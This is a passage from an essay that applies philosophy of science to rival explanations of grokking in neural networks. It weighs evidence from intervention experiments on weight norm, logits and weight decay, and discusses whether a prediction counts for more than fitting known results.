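The formula has only three constants, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the predictions of transformers from 11 training runs and compared the results with other conditions. In a setting based on linear regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on average. It also implies that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of urns. Their measurements agreed except for the last two points, which drifted from the predicted curve.

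The account was built without looking at the weights, so it is compatible with any circuit that produces the right mixture of predictions, and finding such a circuit would not replace it. It can still conflict with other accounts of the model's behaviour. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that with enough different tasks, more training only brings a transformer closer to the generalising strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that it will slowly drift towards memorising even then, and report finding this drift. They tested only settings in which two strategies explain nearly all the behaviour, so the formula may need more terms for richer tasks.

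### Different cases under one name

In the urn experiments, models generalise before they memorise, whereas in grokking they memorise first. These results need not conflict, even though the trade-off and circuit efficiency both rely on a preference for simpler solutions. In grokking, both solutions fit the training examples, so the simpler one can win late in training. In the urn experiments, memorising keeps an advantage on the training data that accumulates during training.

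Rival explanations of what looks like one phenomenon can also apply to different cases. Mitchell points out that honeybee colonies are genetically diverse, unlike most ant colonies, so a model that depends on genetic diversity may explain the division of labour in honeybees but not in most ants. The slingshot explanation of grokking is likely another example, since slingshots appear with Adam but not with plain gradient descent.

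In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that reuses the same weights in successive layers to answer questions like "When was Barack's wife born?" The model has to combine the fact that Barack's wife is Michelle with the fact that Michelle was born in 1964. The expected circuit first retrieves Michelle, the bridge between the two facts, in the middle layers.

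He and colleagues included 40,000 invented facts in the training data, but left 2,000 of them out of the two-step training questions and used those for testing. In an ordinary run, the network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to retrieve the right bridge for test questions, but its answers settled only after a million steps.

He and colleagues then added training questions that used the 2,000 facts in the second step only. Test accuracy again rose late, but the network no longer reached the correct answers through the bridge. They call such a network "fake grokked". When they added questions that used the facts in both steps, the network had the circuit within 300,000 training steps, without the long wait. The late rise and the expected circuit can therefore each occur without the other.

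The difference between the networks showed when they were taught 2,000 new facts. A network with the circuit could use a new fact in the first step of a question but not in the second. The "fake grokked" network memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

He and colleagues tested one architecture and only a few ways of adding questions, and the missing bridge doesn't show what the network did instead. Still, defining grokking by the accuracy curve alone groups together at least two phenomena here. An account of how the bridge circuit forms could be right about one without applying to the other.

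### Partial causes

Several causes often act in the same case. Mitchell argues that a scientific model of one cause describes what would happen if nothing else interfered. Such models are compatible because each leaves out the other causes. Conflict arises when people use them to explain a particular event, since only one combination of causes produced it.

The word "cause" can mean three different things. A necessary cause is one the effect never occurs without. A sufficient cause always produces the effect, given the background conditions. A contributing cause makes the effect more likely, earlier or larger in at least some conditions, and may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

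A single counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. Singh and colleagues trained networks on addition and subtraction without weight decay, and the networks grokked while their weight norm rose throughout, so grokking does not require a falling norm. Singh and colleagues also take this result as evidence against the cleanup phase described by Nanda and colleagues, but that goes too far. The result shows that not every network needs weight decay to remove memorisation. Cleanup may still have happened in a network trained with weight decay.

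Sufficiency is harder to establish because it depends on background conditions. Varma and colleagues showed in a simulation that their mechanism can produce grokking, but a real network might still grok for another reason.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes an experiment with an extra training objective that built in the true structure of the task. The fastest network generalised after 2,000 passes through the data, 2.75 times sooner than it did from the same start without the objective, though other runs stalled. An objective built on a shuffled structure also kept the logits from growing too large, but none of the networks trained with it generalised within the time allowed. Moderate logits may help a network generalise, but they were not sufficient here.

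### Comparing accounts by what an intervention would change

One way to test whether two explanations conflict is to compare what each implies would change under a specific intervention. The idea goes back to manipulability theories of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as treating causes as handles for manipulating effects. The explanations conflict if they imply different results for the same networks, even if nobody can yet run the experiment, but an intervention for which both imply the same result cannot separate them. An explanation that implies nothing about any intervention needs more detail before anyone can compare it.

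Circuit efficiency and weight norm are a good pair to try this on. In the strong form of the weight-norm account, a network generalises because its norm has fallen to the Goldilocks zone. Suppose we rescale all the weights after every training step to keep their norm 30% above the value at which the network normally generalises. The network then stays above the zone, so it should keep failing on the test examples.

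Varma and colleagues don't discuss this intervention, but their circuit-efficiency account seems to imply that the network would still generalise eventually, provided the circuit that follows the rule is the more efficient one. Even with a fixed total norm, the network can lower its loss by moving norm to the circuit that produces larger logits from it. This prediction conflicts with the strong form of the weight-norm account.

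Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, ran this experiment on addition modulo 59, using a small two-layer network. Left alone, it generalised at a norm of about 54.6. They held the norm at four values, with 16 runs for each, and recorded the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy:

| Held norm | Relative to the usual value | Median steps |
|---|---|---|
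| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network generalised at every norm, which counts against the strong claim. At the highest norm, a few runs had not generalised when training stopped after 30,000 steps, but all 12 did in a longer repeat. No run at that norm generalised before step 20,000. Truong and colleagues had earlier stopped training at step 20,000 and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, but the high norm had only delayed it.

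A weaker weight-norm account is still viable, in which the norm affects how long the network takes to generalise. For norms up to 15% above the usual value, the delay grew exponentially with the norm, roughly tripling for each rise of 15 percentage points. This is compatible with circuit efficiency. Truong and colleagues suggest that circuit formation may determine what the network learns while the norm determines when it generalises, but they didn't intervene on the circuits, so this remains a proposal. The norm also had much less effect on the delay in a transformer with layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the values inside the network.

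Researchers need to describe an intervention exactly, because two who both say they "changed the norm" could reach opposite conclusions without either being mistaken. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue freely, the time to generalise changed by a factor of only 1.2 across norms from 30% below to 30% above the usual value. When they held the norm throughout training, the time changed by a factor of 7.3 over a narrower range.

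### Showing that a part matters and showing what it does

Researchers usually test explanations of a network's inner workings by ablation, which means disabling part of the network. Hu and colleagues stress that ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Two explanations may assign the part different roles and still both predict that disabling it would make the network worse.

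Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its song, which suggests that the region helps produce the song. But if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird recovers after a while. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions downstream. Experiments on language models can mislead in the other direction. After researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the model may partly compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head was unimportant.

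Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part supposedly performs, then predicting which quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay the same. For the Fourier circuit, removing the five frequencies shows that the network depends on them. The claim that it uses them to add angles also needs evidence about the intermediate steps, such as the products of sines and cosines in the angle-addition identity.

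Testing rival explanations sometimes takes two interventions. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region in each half of its brain maintains a pattern of activity. Each side might sustain the pattern alone, both might keep a copy, or each might need the other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The results fit a mixture of the proposals, in which either side could sustain the pattern and restore it in the other.

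### What is left to eliminate

Explanations that are compatible as partial causes can still conflict, because researchers often claim to have found more than a contributing cause. *Omnigrok* calls the mismatch between its L-shaped and U-shaped loss curves "the cause of grokking". Varma and colleagues begin by listing five explanations and arguing that the last is correct. After discussing grokking without weight decay, they call theirs "at least one part of the true explanation" when weight decay is present. This weaker claim is easier to defend and leaves more room for the other four explanations.

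Weakening an explanation to "one factor among several" can make it impossible to refute, because almost anything might be one. Researchers who claim a partial cause still need to specify which intervention would change the outcome, in which direction, and preferably by how much.

The relative weight of several causes is also an empirical question. Deaven separates how often a cause operates from how strongly it acts when it does. To compare strengths, she proposes varying two causes independently and seeing what happens in all four combinations. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, has results that fit this design. Raising the norm also makes the logits larger, so the earlier experiment could not show which of the two lengthened the delay. Truong separated them by dividing the logits by a fixed number before calculating the loss, which leaves the weights alone.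 The median steps to generalise on addition modulo 59 were as follows:

| | Logits not divided | Logits divided by 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | 3,675 | 1,700 |
| Norm 15% higher | 12,600 | 3,450 |

With the higher norm, dividing the logits removed all of the extra delay. When Truong instead chose the divisor to return the logits to their usual size, 83% of the extra delay disappeared, and 89% on addition modulo 97. The norm therefore seems to act mostly by making the logits larger, which brings the softmax closer to the collapse that Prieto and colleagues describe. On this evidence, the weight-norm and softmax-collapse accounts describe successive steps in one causal chain. With a squared-error loss, however, raising the norm still lengthened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, but not through the size of the logits.

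The table also shows why assigning each cause a fixed percentage of the delay would be misleading. Raising the norm multiplies the time by 3.4 when the logits are left alone, but by only 2.0 when they are divided by 1.7. Comparisons also depend on how much each cause is varied. Truong and colleagues found that raising the norm by 53% changed the grokking time about 19-fold, while raising the learning rate eightfold changed it only about twofold. There is no neutral way to match the two ranges, but the much larger effect of the smaller change is good evidence that the norm was the stronger influence in that experiment.

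The frequencies of different causes are harder to interpret. The philosopher John Beatty doubts that we can learn much from them in evolution, because they depend on historical accidents. Deaven replies that the frequencies help predict new cases. Beatty's doubt applies more strongly to grokking, because experimenters choose the cases. For example, the share of published runs that involve slingshots depends largely on how many people use Adam without weight decay.

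Compatible explanations do not always need to be combined into one. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) argue against Mitchell that integration suits some complex systems but is not always the best research strategy. A search may also end without finding a single main cause, as one study of optimisers did. Even then, an intervention can rule out a proposed cause for the cases it was supposed to explain by showing that it has no effect in them.

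## Fitting known results and predicting new ones

Truong and colleagues' conclusion that a high weight norm only delays grokking fits the longer runs, but they had already seen those runs when they reached it. That hardly matters for this conclusion, which is little more than a description of what the networks did. It matters more for an explanation of why a high norm delays grokking, because several mechanisms could fit the same runs, and a researcher who already has the curves can adjust a mechanism until it fits.

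Philosophers have argued since the 19th century over whether a result supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. Mill thought such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists.

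### What counts as a prediction

Accommodation means fitting an account to results that are already known. A prediction ordinarily concerns something that nobody has yet observed, but many philosophers now use a wider test, which John Worrall helped to develop. A result is use-novel for an account if nobody used it to build the account, no matter when it was discovered. A novel prediction is then a use-novel result that the account implies.

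The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. The point in the orbit closest to the Sun slowly shifts, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Newton's theory didn't explain all of the shift. General relativity accounts for the rest. Einstein seems not to have used the shift to build his theory, though historians disagree. If he didn't, the shift counts as a novel prediction even though it was discovered more than 50 years before the theory.

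Dates are a poor guide because they depend on accidents. Brush (2010), in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, tells how German astronomers travelled to the Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914 to measure how far the Sun bends starlight. At the time, Einstein's theory implied 0.87 seconds of arc. War broke out, the Russians arrested the astronomers, and nobody made the measurement. In 1915 Einstein revised the theory and the figure became 1.74, which a British expedition confirmed in 1919. If the Germans had measured the angle accurately in 1914, 1.74 would have been a known result before Einstein derived it, even if his reasoning had been the same.

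In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that how well a result supports a theory depends on whether anyone needed the result to build the theory, not on which came first. His usual example is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour. One can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern of bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The pattern supports that wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that supports the wave theory itself. The same reasoning applies to the formula that Wurgaft and colleagues proposed for in-context learning. They set its three constants using 11 training runs, so its fit to those runs is weak evidence for the formula, while its success in other conditions is much better evidence.

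### Whether accommodated results count at all

In 1984 the philosopher Giere argued that the facts used to build a theory cannot support it, because they had no chance of refuting it. Deborah Mayo replies with an example in which someone calculates the mean of the test scores of every student in a class, then claims that the mean is the number they calculated. This procedure guarantees that the claim will fit the scores, whatever they are, but a false claim about the mean could not fit them. The scores are therefore excellent evidence for the claim.

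Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out another odd consequence of Giere's view. Suppose a theory has correctly predicted a hundred results, and scientists then modify it to cover one more. On that view, the new version would have no support, because they built it to fit all 101 results, while the less adequate original would keep the support of its hundred predictions.

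So fitting a known result gives an explanation some support, and how much depends on what is already settled. Researchers studying grokking are still unsure what kind of process is involved, whereas in the class only one number was in doubt. A curve that every account fits does little to settle which kind of process it is.

### Why prediction might count for more

Measurements contain random errors, and an account with many adjustable parts can fit the errors along with the real pattern. This overfitting tends to make predictions worse. The philosophers Hitchcock and Sober argue that someone who has all the data before choosing an account may overfit without knowing it. If the account then gets further data right, it probably wasn't overfitted.

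In some cases, one can measure the risk directly. For a model with $k$ adjustable numbers, a standard estimate of how well it will predict, due to Akaike, is

$$\ln \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version}) - k$$

Suppose that a model with two adjustable parameters reaches a log probability of −50 and a model with ten reaches −45. The larger model fits the data better, but subtracting one point per parameter gives the smaller model a score of −52 and the larger one −55, so the smaller model should predict new data better. Hitchcock and Sober accept that once we have such scores, it makes no difference whether a model predicted the existing data or was fitted to them afterward.

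Nobody can calculate a score like this for most accounts of grokking. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, explain that the method requires counting adjustable parts, and that even Newtonian mechanics could count as one theory or many, depending on how its laws are grouped. For such accounts, correctly predicting new results is one of the few checks on overfitting.

People who train networks keep a test set for the same reason. A network can reach 100% training accuracy by memorising, and an explanation can likewise fit every published curve without containing anything true. But the premise that fitting noise spoils predictions holds only as a tendency, because large networks sometimes fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new examples. *What is overfitting* (2021) notes that this is puzzling only if one expects simpler models to generalise better. The premise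 is probably more reliable for explanations than for networks, because the training procedure may favour solutions that generalise, and nothing comparable guides a researcher adjusting an explanation.

Peter Lipton argues that theorists can't bend a theory to fit a result they don't know. When they have to fit an awkward result they do know, they may fudge the theory by adding something that is hard to reconcile with the rest of it. For example, chemists once believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, some of them proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

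Lipton argues that scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory contains a fudge, especially when the theory is their own, so even when we can inspect the theory, it helps to know how they arrived at it. His premise seems right for deep learning. *Omnigrok*, for instance, needs an extra step to explain why networks grok arithmetic tables from an ordinary starting norm, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the step is natural. But the step implies that ordered representations of the numbers need smaller weights than random ones, which researchers can measure without looking at the delay. Douglas and Magnus describe a similar case from chemistry. Argon did not fit Mendeleev's periodic table, so chemists added a column. The column could have been just a patch, but it soon led to successful predictions of neon and other gases.

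Whewell's argument, that a successful prediction would otherwise be a coincidence, is the most popular and the weakest as people usually state it:

1. If an account fits a result, something must explain the fit.
2. If researchers built the account to fit the result, that explains it.
3. If they did not, only the truth of the account can explain it.
4. So a fit is evidence of truth only if researchers did not build it in.

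The first premise is mistaken, because what an account implies is a matter of logic and has no cause. The researchers' choice of an account that implies this particular result does need explaining. The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. As Dellsén notes, an account can be correct even though researchers built it to fit, so the two explanations do not compete.

The philosopher White repairs the argument by treating success as evidence about the researchers. If they choose an account without using a result, and the account turns out to fit it, their way of choosing accounts is more likely to be reliable. In an example from Patrick Maher, one person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses before they happen, then predicts heads on the 100th. Another watches the 99 tosses, writes them down and also predicts heads. Most people would trust the first person more. The chance of getting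 all 99 tosses right by luck is $(1/2)^{99}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$, so the first person almost certainly has some method.

In Marc Lange's variation on Maher's example, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, so someone who merely watched them has about as good a reason to expect tails next as someone who predicted them all. In Maher's version, the tosses look random, so only the predictor's success suggests that they follow a pattern.

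White's argument still holds, but it depends on how many people were guessing. Douglas and Magnus cite Eric Barnes's point that if enough people forecast coin tosses, someone will succeed by luck. If 1,000 people guess ten tosses at random, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%.

### The case for logic alone

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and that those grounds make the hypothesis stronger. If the hypothesis was only a guess, he thought that proposing it before seeing the data gave it no extra support.

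Colin Howson turned this into a calculation. Suppose two general theories each start with a probability of 20%. The first implies the result outright. The second has an adjustable number with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives the result, so the version with that value starts at 2%. That version and the first theory both imply the result, so observing it leaves the ratio of their probabilities at ten to one in favour of the first theory. The calculation doesn't depend on what the theorists intended or on whether the result was known before the theories were proposed.

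Howson's calculation seems right when we can see everything relevant to a theory. On every standard account of justification, how someone thought of a hypothesis is irrelevant. That leaves weak predictivism, the view that prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as the absence of fudging. White considers this view uncontroversial. Prediction loses its value as a sign once we can check directly for what it indicates, but Douglas and Magnus reply that working scientists never see everything relevant to a theory.

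The history can also count in favour of accommodation. *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (2021) opens with the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a theorist who makes a real prediction doesn't know the experimental result, but the experimenter knows the theoretical one. Dellsén argues that people may therefore manipulate data to confirm a prediction, whereas nobody can have manipulated old data to fit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Arthur Eddington, who analysed the 1919 eclipse, was known to be enthusiastic about relativity, and astronomers wondered whether he had picked the observations that agreed with it. Less committed observers confirmed his result at an eclipse in 1922. The concern applies to deep learning too, even without fraud, because researchers often test their own accounts and choose the settings for the test.

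### What persuaded physicists

Brush (1995), in *Dynamics of Theory Change*, asked whether scientists give extra weight to novel predictions, meaning predictions of results not yet known when the prediction was made. His cases from physics suggest that scientists usually gave such predictions little extra weight.

The bending of starlight observed during the 1919 eclipse made Einstein famous, but experts considered the already known shift in Mercury's orbit stronger evidence for general relativity. Astronomers had tried for decades to explain that shift and failed. The bending of starlight was new, so critics could still look for other causes, such as a large atmosphere around the Sun. Ruling these out took several years. An atmosphere dense enough to bend the light, for example, would also have slowed passing comets.

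Quantum mechanics won over the experts between 1925 and 1927, before anyone had confirmed a prediction it made in advance. It quickly solved puzzles that the older quantum theory could not. Physicists also cared about more than whether a theory fit known results or predicted new ones. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, found that the first leading scientists to adopt special relativity did so largely for its mathematical elegance.

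Some scientists did give predictions extra weight. Arthur Compton argued that his own prediction about X-rays deserved more credit than an explanation of a known effect. C. W. Oseen, who chaired the Nobel committee for physics, held back the prize for quantum mechanics because the theory had made no successful predictions in advance. He relented only after the discovery of the positron in 1932. Brush himself thinks that Mendeleev's predictions of new elements helped to persuade chemists, though Scerri and Worrall dispute this.

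Physicists may have been wrong to value Mercury's orbit as evidence, but I think they had a good reason, because rival theories had failed to explain it. That reason has little to do with how long the orbit had been known. The grokking curves are also known results, but several rival accounts already fit them, so fitting them is weaker evidence for any one account.

A successful prediction can also come from a wrong account. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld combined relativity with Niels Bohr's model of the atom and correctly predicted fine details of the light that atoms emit. For about nine years, physicists counted this as important evidence for both. Then quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's model, and physicists derived Sommerfeld's formula from the new theory.

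### Three accounts and a new experiment

Bayes' rule gives the effect of rivals. An account's probability after a result is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the result if the account is true.

Suppose accounts A, B and C each start with a probability of one third, and the familiar grokking curve has a probability of 0.9 under each. Multiplying all three by 0.9 leaves them equal. The curve may count against a fourth account that fits it badly, but it cannot favor any of these three over the others.

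Now someone runs a new experiment. The result that occurs had a probability of 0.9 on account A, 0.5 on B and 0.1 on C. For A, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.6$$

B stays at about 33%, and C falls to about 7%. If the starting probabilities had been 50% for C, 30% for B and 20% for A, the experiment would have reversed the order, to about 13% for C, 39% for B and 47% for A.

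The formula has no term for when anyone observed the result, so an old result that separated the accounts equally well would have had the same effect, as Howson argued. In practice, old and new results differ in where the 0.9 comes from. If researchers could have adjusted account B to fit any of ten different curves equally well, the grokking curve had a probability of only about 0.1 on B before the adjustment. In that case, the known curve does separate the accounts, in favour of A and C.

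A related difficulty is the problem of old evidence. A result that we already know has a probability of 1, so strictly speaking it can't raise the probability of any explanation. Howson's solution is to use the probabilities that one would have assigned without knowing the result. This works in principle, but people who work on grokking have all seen the curve, and it is hard for them to judge what an explanation would have led them to expect if they hadn't. With a new experiment, they can write down their probabilities before they see the result.

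### Counting prime weights

Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an absurd explanation of grokking and double descent to show how little a good fit can mean. In double descent, test loss falls, rises, and then unexpectedly falls again as researchers retrain a network at larger and larger sizes. Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded the weights to whole numbers and counted how many were prime. The count, which does not use the test answers, tracked test performance in both phenomena. They also supplied a mock mechanism, in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data make training slightly favour prime weights.

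This account does well if judged only by its fit. It fits two puzzling results with one quantity, and Jeffares and van der Schaar averaged over ten random starts, so the pattern is not a fluke of a single run. The account has hardly any adjustable numbers, so a penalty for them would barely affect it.

The pattern appears because the prime count is a crude measure of how large the weights are. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a weight isn't counted until it reaches about 1.5 and rounds to 2, the smallest prime. In the grokking network, most weights start close to zero and grow later in training, around when test accuracy rises. In double descent, the count also increases because larger networks have more weights.

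The underlying fault is that one can calculate countless quantities from a network's weights, and many will rise with test accuracy. Mayo discusses a similar fault in a study that compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. The prime count's fault differs from overfitting and fudging, since the count is neither fitted to noise nor adjusted to save an older theory.

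Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that an account must predict results beyond the data that inspired it. That is right, but not every successful new prediction is enough. If someone trained the same network from another random start, the prime count would probably track test accuracy again, and the absurd account would have made a successful prediction. Bode's law, a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, had two such successes: it correctly gave the distance of Uranus and the position of the asteroid belt. But nobody had a mechanism for it, and Neptune turned out to be far from the predicted position.

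A useful test has to separate the prime count from the size of the weights. In a network that starts with very large weights and shrinks them, the count might well fall as test accuracy rises. Another test is to change the weights directly. In many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output the same. This changes the prime count but not the accuracy, so prime weights cannot explain why the trained network's answers are right.

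The same operation usually changes the weight norm, so the norm can't be what makes the answers right either. A more plausible quantity can therefore also track test accuracy without producing it at that moment. This doesn't refute the weight-norm account, which is about how the norm affects further training. But Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves doubt that an explanation based on the size of the weights would offer much broader insight than one based on the primes.

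### Predictions when runs are cheap

It can be hard for others to tell whether a prediction about grokking came before the evidence, because a small experiment needs only modest computing resources and can be run in private. Eclipses, by contrast, are rare and their dates are public. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" what she has already seen. They consider such deception rare, but in deep learning something similar can happen without any dishonesty. A researcher might try several learning rates and dataset sizes, find a combination at which the predicted effect appears, and blame poor settings for the runs where it doesn't.

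A successful prediction can be much weaker evidence if the researcher tried several settings and reported only that the effect appeared in at least one. Suppose a predicted effect has a 90% chance of appearing in a run if the account is true and a 20% chance if it is false. One success in a single planned run then favours the account by a factor of 4.5. If the researcher instead tries ten settings and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is nearly 100% if the account is true and about 89% if it is false ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). The reported success then favours the account by a factor of only about 1.1.

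Repeating an experiment in one chosen setting with new random initializations can show that the effect was not a fluke of one run. But after the first few repeats, every explanation implies that the next run will look much the same, so further successes do not count as independent evidence for any one of them.

Experiments that need little compute also help sceptics, who can repeat them at settings the original researchers never tried. The results are new to everyone, so they can test an explanation even if the original "prediction" wasn't honest. When nobody repeats the work, preregistration, or publishing a prediction and a plan before the runs, would give readers some protection.

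Reporting failed predictions also helps. In an online discussion, one of the researchers who proposed circuit efficiency said the team had tried some quantitative predictions with little success. They had guessed that the size of a circuit's logits would follow a power of its weight norm, but nearly all the evidence they collected seemed to contradict this. The researcher added that the team might have measured the wrong thing, since some of the measurements came from networks trained on random answers. The failure weakens the quantitative version of the explanation, but reporting it makes the team's successes easier to trust.

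### When an account implies nothing about a result

In the same discussion, a reader asked which other explanations of grokking could have made the same predictions as circuit efficiency. This is the right question, since by Bayes' rule a result that every explanation predicts favours none of them. The researcher replied that most of the others make no prediction either way. They are partial hypotheses that cover a small range of questions, and people with limited time and computing power have to work with such hypotheses. The slingshot explanation, for instance, makes no predictions about how much weight norm each circuit needs, or about ungrokking and semi-grokking, two effects that circuit efficiency predicts near the critical dataset size.

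The reader thought that an account should lose credit if it implies nothing about a grokking result, unless its supporters haven't worked out the details yet. The researcher said they had meant this, and agreed that it is useful to know where an account makes no prediction.

Whether such an account should lose credit depends on which accounts it competes with. Suppose we would give a result a probability of 0.5 without any account of it. An account that implies nothing about the result leaves the probability at 0.5, while a bolder one raises it to 0.9. If the result occurs, the bolder account gains on the other by a factor of 1.8. If it doesn't occur, the bolder account loses by a factor of five, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.1. The account that makes no prediction avoids this risk, so it shouldn't get the same credit when the result occurs.

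Evidence for one account counts against another only if they cannot both be true. Slingshots could drive grokking in networks trained with Adam and no weight decay, even if circuit efficiency correctly explains grokking in networks with weight decay. The slingshot explanation has no implications for critical dataset sizes, which is a weakness if it is meant to explain grokking in general, but not if it is meant to explain only networks trained with Adam and no weight decay.

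Sometimes an account seems to imply nothing only because nobody has stated it fully. The researcher asked what the random-wandering account implies once a network has reached a solution that generalises. If the network can drift away again, long training on the same data should eventually undo grokking, but the team had not seen this in runs that often continued well past grokking. If it cannot drift away, it should keep the rule when training continues on less data, yet some networks lose it. These deductions came from a supporter of a rival account, and someone who believed in random wandering might specify the drift differently.

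## Why small experiments often cannot tell explanations apart

A new prediction can separate two accounts only if they disagree about the result. In small experiments on grokking they often agree, even about experiments that nobody has run before. A general argument suggests that this should be common in a toy setting, meaning a small artificial task and model that researchers choose because the phenomenon shows clearly there:

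1. Researchers pick the setting because the phenomenon appears in it.
2. They build their accounts on results from that setting, so every account still in use fits the main ones.
3. The setting has few controls, such as weight decay, the size of the starting weights and the amount of training data, and each one changes several proposed causes at once.
4. So when someone changes a control, the surviving accounts usually imply the same result.

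An ordinary network that learns to read handwritten digits does not grok. To make one grok in *Omnigrok*, Liu and his co-authors cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the starting weights by a constant greater than 1. They chose both changes using their weight-norm account, which counts in its favor. But large starting weights also make training lazy, so the lazy-training account can also explain the result.

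Many of the experiments also use the same tasks. Bertolotti and Cazzola found that researchers most often study grokking on small algorithmic tasks such as modular addition. If an explanation could not fit the late rise in test accuracy on these tasks, researchers would probably have dropped it before testing it elsewhere.

Weight decay is the clearest example of a control that changes many things at once. Increasing it affects the norm, the logits and the balance between circuits. It also lowers the norm at which networks generalise, which Truong and colleagues measured as about 63 with a decay of 0.3, 55 with 1 and 49 with 3. The third premise holds for the controls that people most often vary, but not for every intervention, since an experimenter can also hold the norm fixed directly.

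### More weight decay, earlier grokking

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* describes a typical experiment of this kind. The 2026 paper reports ten runs at each strength of weight decay on arithmetic modulo 97. The networks grokked after about 12,700 steps with a decay of 0.1, 4,900 with 0.3, 3,150 with 0.5 and 2,100 with 1. Most accounts of grokking imply this direction:

| Account | What weight decay does | What follows for the delay |
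|---|---|---|
| Weight norm (*Omnigrok*) | Shrinks the weights to the norm at which the network generalises | Inversely proportional to the decay |
| Fourier circuit and cleanup (Nanda and colleagues) | Drives the network towards the circuit and removes memorised components | Longer with less decay |
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | Shifts norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one | Longer with less decay |
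| Lazy to feature learning (Kumar and colleagues) | Pulls the weights away from their starting values | Inversely proportional to the decay, under certain conditions |
| Softmax collapse (Prieto and colleagues) | Keeps the logits small enough for learning to continue | Longer, or endless, with too little decay |
| Slingshots (Thilak and colleagues) | Makes the slingshots disappear | None |

A result in the expected direction doesn't favour any of the first five accounts over the others. It also isn't much of a prediction for any of them, because Power and colleagues had reported that weight decay helps networks generalise before anyone proposed these accounts, and Nanda and colleagues observed the longer waits in their own networks.

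The exact shape of the relation does not separate the weight-norm and lazy-training accounts either, because they share the same formula. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that large starting weights and small weight decay can produce a late switch out of lazy training, and adds that other conditions may produce one too. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a delay proportional to

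$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\beta$ the momentum, which sets how much of each training step carries over into the next. Kim found that the delay on modular addition followed this formula. The match supports the formula, but other accounts also imply the division by $\lambda$.

The measured wait isn't exactly inversely proportional to the weight decay. In the runs modulo 97, increasing the decay tenfold shortened the wait only sixfold. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* therefore subtracts the time to memorise and adjusts for how far the norm fell. The adjusted delay multiplied by the decay should be constant, but it dropped from 625 at a decay of 0.1 to 447 at 0.5, which is more than the variation between runs. An explanation that had predicted this drop would have gained support over its rivals, but the accounts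 in the table are not precise enough to predict it.

Stronger weight decay helps grokking only within a certain range. None of the runs modulo 97 grokked with a decay of 0.01 or less. With a decay of 2, only three of ten did, after about 44,000 steps, and with 5 none did. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in a network of about 12,000 weights that adds modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without decay, 27% with 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and zero with 1. The paper presents this as agreement with *Omnigrok*, which it is, but the other accounts can explain the fall just as easily, because very strong decay stops a network from learning much at all.

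Comparing networks at the same weight decay can be misleading. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that a simple network trained with plain gradient descent grokked fastest with a decay of 0.001, while a transformer trained with a version of Adam did best with 5, which is 5,000 times as much. If both networks had the same decay, at least one of them would be far from its best setting. When each had its best decay, the faster network grokked only 1.9 times as fast as the other.

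### What a solvable model proves

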